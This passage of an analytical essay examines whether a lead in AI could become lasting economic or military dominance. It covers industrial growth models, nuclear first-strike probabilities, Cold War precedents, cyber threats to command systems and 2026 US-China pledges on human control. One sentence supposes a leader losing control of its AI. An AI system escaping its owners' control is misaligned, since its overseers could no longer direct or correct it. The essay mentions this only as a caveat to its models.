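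Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used better data, the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder used these tables to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested nearly everything. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If half of output went to consumption, output would double every 20 months. The existing economy would need several years to reach that pace because it has few robots and needs more electricity.

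Binder points out that a two-year head start would give a country four times its rival's production. This implies that production doubles every year, so a six-month head start would give it only 1.4 times its rival's production. A lead of months would become decisive only if the doubling time fell to weeks or months.

Factories take time to build, which could cancel a short lead. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that robot makers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes as little as six to nine months to build in China but usually two years or more in the West. Suppose the United States developed AI that could run humanoid robots six months before China did. If each country then built a factory, taking 24 months in the United States and eight in China, China would start production ten months earlier. The United States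 could avoid this by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months.

Growth is also limited by the supply of parts, since the world makes enough precision gears for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year would clearly be possible by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They leave out robots that build robots, so their figures describe the start of an industrial explosion rather than its later speed. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to general AI and still achieve industrial dominance.

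### Why many economists expect slower growth

Most economic forecasts are far below these figures. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) collects estimates that AI would raise output by 1% to 45%, mostly over about ten years, if it replaced only part of human work. Even if the country in the opening example gained the full 45% and the others gained nothing, its share would rise only from 25% to 33%. The Council also cites an estimate that growth could reach 45% a year if AI did every human task, but excludes this case from its analysis.

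The main reason for the low forecasts is that the slowest tasks in production limit the rest, as they can in AI research. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls these tasks weak links. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Jones accepts that AI could speed up growth, but only once it has automated the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) endorses this reasoning.

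Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this with American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In one of their results, reported in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), output would be 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come sooner. If the country in the opening example grew 13% a year and the rest of the world grew 3%, it would need 36 years to reach 90% of world output.

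Binder replies that weak links matter less for physical production. If people were still needed for one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Expensive childcare or live music would hold down measured growth without stopping factories from making more drones. The two sides are partly measuring different things, and physical production is more relevant to a contest between states. But Binder assumes AI that can do all the work in mines, factories and construction, and weak links could delay the development of such AI.

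Any such delay shortens the leader's advantage. If the last weak links take 15 years to automate, a follower six months behind in AI has plenty of time to copy the technology before it transforms the economy.

### What else the models leave out

RAND's model gives a similar result when AI and people are not perfect substitutes. Dominance is still possible, but a deployment gap widens the income gap less while human workers remain important.

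The model's constant parameters are a more serious problem. Suppose self-improvement sets λx at 0.1 for five years, then runs into limits, and imitation lowers λx to −0.2. Ignoring the other feedback, the technology gap grows by 65%, then returns to its original size in two and a half years. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap would tend to become very large but not infinite. Over 20 years, a follower would also have many chances to change its policies or find allies. The model includes neither third countries nor trade in goods.

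The model assumes that AI does what its owners want. If the leader lost control of its AI, rapid growth would no longer make the leader dominant, however far behind the follower was.

### Signs that a lead is becoming permanent

RAND recommends watching the feedback instead of waiting for a particular AI capability. The most useful signs would be these:

| What to measure | Sign that the lead is fading | Sign that it is growing |
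|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag in AI | Steady or shorter with each generation | Longer with each generation |
| Learning from use | Models improve equally with few customers | Developers with more customers improve faster |
| Spending on AI hardware | Followers keep pace | The leader's share rises with its AI income |
| National growth rates | Followers match a jump within a year or two | A large difference lasts for five years or more |

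The table gives the lag in months because a gap in test scores can widen while the lag stays about the same, as seems to have happened in late 2026. In RAND's model, a widening score gap would count as a growing technology gap, although the follower could close it within months if the leader's progress slowed.

In late 2025, companies were spending about $410 billion a year on cloud infrastructure. That was 0.4% of world output, close to the bottom of the 0.3% to 10% range for μ. With the values of λx and λh in the earlier hardware example, reinvested profits could make a lead grow only if μ were above about 2.6%, even with the strongest learning from use the model allows. Spending is presumably a larger share of output in the United States than in the world as a whole, so the leader may reach that level well before the global figure does.

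## Whether a lead can be turned into military dominance

A leader could turn its lead into dominance much faster by force than through growth, so the lead wouldn't have to last long. But the capability gap would have to be large enough for the leader to defeat the defences of all the rival's armed forces before the rival could respond. If the rival had nuclear weapons, the leader would have to stop nearly all of them.

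### The Gulf War and the claim about nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a decisive technological lead. It puts the deaths at 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He points out that the coalition's better tank sights, guided bombs and early stealth aircraft were not unimaginable technology.

The coalition also had these weapons in service before the crisis began. It took more than five months to gather its forces, then bombed Iraq's army for over five weeks before the ground war. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the technology was so effective only because badly trained Iraqi troops made serious mistakes. The coalition aimed only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

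Iraq had no nuclear weapons, which is the biggest difference from a contest between the United States and China. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would overcome nuclear weapons too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. As evidence that missile defence can work, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. But if those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, each of the roughly three that got through could have destroyed a city.

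### Why a retaliatory force is hard to destroy

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence will probably survive. Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still reply with a devastating one. To remove that ability, an attacker must destroy the state's nuclear weapons, stop launch orders from reaching them or intercept the missiles after launch.

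AI looks most useful against mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers or driving faster, and none of these requires AI as good as the attacker's.

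Submarines are harder to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and background noise masks the little sound they make. Winter-Levy says they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attack. The US Navy had a temporary advantage at times from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines, but even then it could not have destroyed all of them at once.

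Better intelligence doesn't help against the deepest command bunkers, some of which are 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Missile defence is also extremely expensive. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Above all, nobody can rehearse the attack against the real target. A government would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on its analysts' belief that they had found every target. AI could also make that belief less reliable. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine".

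### The odds of a perfect strike

Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, reports that the guests think even a 95% effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged.

Suppose a state has 100 weapons it could retaliate with, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

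| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

The result changes if the weapons are not independent. If the same 100 warheads are on five submarines, 20 on each, the attacker has only five targets. The average number of surviving warheads is still five, but the chance that none survives is 0.95^5, or 77%.

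An attack on command systems could disable the whole arsenal at once. Suppose it had a 50% chance of blocking every launch order and otherwise did nothing. The chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 0.6% to just over 50%, even though the attacker would be no better at finding weapons. Nuclear states have prepared for the loss of command. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may order the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

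Linked failures can also hurt the attacker. If AI raised the chance of destroying each weapon to 99.9%, but there was a 10% chance that the rival's decoys had fooled the whole targeting system, the chance of destroying every weapon would be about 81%, and better missiles could not raise it above 90%.

Whether a lead brings military dominance depends heavily on how much damage a government would accept. Winter-Levy says that most academics consider a strike pointless if even a tenth of the rival's weapons survive. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. In the 95% example, the attacker has about a 99% chance that no more than ten weapons survive. Few leaders would accept the damage ten weapons could do, but a frightened rival can't be certain that the attacker wouldn't.

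### If AI makes weapons cheap

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a successful first strike has been impossible mainly because of its cost. Suppose a rival can build a new missile for $1 million, but the leader must spend $10 million on an interceptor to stop it. The rival can then add missiles for much less than the leader spends to stop them. If AI did most of the design work and paperwork, the leader's interceptor might cost only $100,000, while a rival without such AI would still pay $1 million for each new missile.

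Missile defence could then intercept weapons that a first strike missed. If it stopped 80% of the surviving weapons in the 95% example, each of the original 100 would have only a 1% chance of getting through, and the chance that none got through would rise from 0.6% to 37%.

But the interceptor in Pimpale's example becomes 100 times cheaper, while the article forecasts that AI could cut military costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and a defender may need several interceptors for each missile. Pimpale also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of this work for free and production costs stayed the same, a rocket would still cost a third to a half as much as before. Pimpale expects parts to become cheaper too, because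 much of their price pays for design and testing.

This argument is about a large lead that lasts for years, because the leader would have to build huge satellite networks and missile defences. Its rival would see them being built and could expand its arsenal, or attack before they were finished.

According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, the winner of the race will not rule the world if deterrence survives. If deterrence fails, countries will take great risks to restore it, which endangers everyone, including the winner.

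### The American atomic monopoly

The United States could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation between its first atomic test in July 1945 and the Soviet Union's in August 1949. The US government later declassified the stockpile figures below.

| Year | American bombs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Secretary of State James Byrnes hopes the bomb will make Soviet diplomats more flexible, but a conference in London ends without agreement |
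| 1946 | 9 | Washington proposes international control of atomic energy, and Moscow rejects its terms |
| 1947 | 13 | President Truman learns how few bombs he has |
| 1948 | 50 | Stalin blockades West Berlin, and Truman sends B-29 bombers to Britain |
| 1949 | 170 | Stalin lifts the blockade in May and tests a bomb in August |

For most of its four-year atomic monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that none of the 50 bombs the country had in mid-1948 was assembled. Assembling each one took 39 men more than two days. About 30 bombers could carry them, all at one base in New Mexico, and they would have needed airfields overseas to reach most Soviet targets. The B-29s that Truman sent to Britain were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

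In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected Soviet industry to lose only 30% to 40% of its capacity even if every bomb reached its target. It thought the attack might kill 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

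Historians mostly agree that the monopoly brought little diplomatic gain. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), describes American officials who overestimated how long it would last and what they could gain from it. Just before the Soviet test, American intelligence thought the most likely date was mid-1953. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), finds that the monopoly made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also less willing to compromise, because he didn't want to look intimidated. In Berlin, he kept up the blockade for months after the bombers arrived but did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city.

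The nuclear monopoly probably helped the United States protect Western Europe after most of the American army had gone home. But protecting allies is far easier than controlling an opponent. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and did not want to start another war.

The shortage of bombs has no close parallel in AI, because a developer can copy a model as soon as it is trained. The other obstacles are more relevant, because the leader would still have to reach its targets, protect its allies from the rival's army and be willing to attack.

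### The shorter lead in the hydrogen bomb

The American lead in the hydrogen bomb was shorter. The United States tested a device of about ten megatons in November 1952, but it weighed some 80 tons and no aircraft could have dropped it. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb that an aircraft could carry. The Soviets first tested a design comparable to the American one in November 1955. The lead was therefore nine months or three years, depending on what counts as the same capability.

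By then the United States had far more usable force than during its atomic monopoly. It had about 1,170 nuclear weapons in 1953, and later estimates put the Soviet stockpile at around 120. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that some officials wanted to exploit this superiority before it disappeared. President Eisenhower's government considered preventive war and formally rejected it in 1954. Eisenhower asked what the victor would do with a ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

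The American advantage was greatest several years after the Soviet Union had matched the original invention, because building up a force took longer than the lead lasted.

### From a model to an armed force

Most of the weapons in Aschenbrenner's argument are physical, so engineers have to build and test prototypes, factories have to produce the weapons in quantity, and soldiers have to learn to use and repair them. Small drones are among the quickest weapons to produce. Ukraine had hardly any drone industry in 2022, but its government says it made more than two million small drones in 2024.

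Missile interceptors take much longer. Lockheed Martin made about 500 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2024, and these are designed to stop missiles with shorter ranges than those that would cross the Pacific. Suppose the leader wanted 1,000 interceptors, the low end of Aschenbrenner's "thousands", for each of 300 enemy missiles, and started at Lockheed's rate.

| Time in which production doubles | Interceptors after six months | Time to make 300,000 |
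|---|---|---|
| Never | 250 | 600 years |
| 1 year | about 300 | 9 to 10 years |
| 1 month | about 2,600 | 13 months |

Aschenbrenner expects robot factories that build more robot factories to shorten these times. If output doubled every year, roughly the pace Binder calculated for a fully automated economy, a leader six months ahead would gain almost nothing. If it doubled every month, that leader would have about nine interceptors per missile, which might matter if the interceptors could tell warheads from decoys.

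The leader also has to finish before its rival has an answer, which can be much simpler than the weapon itself:

leader's opportunity = time until the rival has a countermeasure − time the leader needs to field the weapon

Suppose a new sensor network takes 24 months to build. The rival notices it after six months and needs another 12 to produce decoys, so the decoys are ready six months before the network works. If AI cut the building time to nine months, the leader would have nine months to use the network before the decoys were ready.

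Software can avoid most of this delay. Winter-Levy worries that AI could suddenly get better at interpreting intelligence that a state already collects. The leader would not have to build anything visible, so its rival might not know that it needed a countermeasure. A lead of a few months could be enough to create a period in which the rival has no countermeasure.

Even then, armed forces would have to check the results, rewrite their plans and rehearse. Winter-Levy expects these political and institutional delays to outlast many of the technical ones. Autonomous weapons would reduce the need for trained crews, but commanders would still have to learn how the weapons behave. How long governments would take is very uncertain, especially if they thought a rival was about to overtake them.

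### Why cyber operations are the likeliest exception

Cyberattacks need no new factories, and a state with an AI system that can carry out one attack can run many copies of that system. A short lead could therefore let a state attack quickly and on a large scale. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, but also one of the hardest to assess.

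The attack might work without destroying anything, by delaying a rival's response long enough for other forces to act. Weapons that would otherwise survive or fail independently could then be lost together. But nuclear command networks are among the best protected in the world. The American network has more than 150 systems, and states use different software and radio frequencies and some equipment that isn't digital at all. An intruder also risks discovery, and the rival could mistake spying for the start of a nuclear attack.

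Cyber weapons are also poorly suited to making threats. A government can display a missile and still use it later, but if it reveals how it can get into a rival's network, the rival will try to fix the weakness. A secret cyber advantage is therefore more useful for a surprise attack than for lasting control over another country, unless the leading country can keep finding new weaknesses faster than its rival repairs them.

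A code-breaking quantum computer would mainly help its owner gather intelligence, and the owner would still need weapons to act on it. The owner would learn nothing from submarines that send no messages, or from messages protected by secret keys that the armed forces had handed out in advance.

### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). When Xi visited the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight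 deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the September agreements.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", which is much broader.

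China's official account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

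The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle of human involvement necessary but insufficient, because nuclear states have no agreed definitions and no way to hold one another to account. Without an agreed definition, an officer who spends two seconds approving a list of targets could count as involved. Even a strict rule would let a leader use AI to design weapons, search for submarines and plan an attack for a human to approve. The agreement could make an accidental war less likely but would do little to stop a country from turning a lead in AI into military power.

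Both countries are also still preparing for deterrence to get harder. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February without a successor. The United States is developing the Golden Dome missile defence, and China is expanding its nuclear forces. More warheads can offset better targeting if they are on separate launchers. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each weapon has a 37% chance of destroying an entire arsenal of 100 weapons, but a 13% chance if there are 200.
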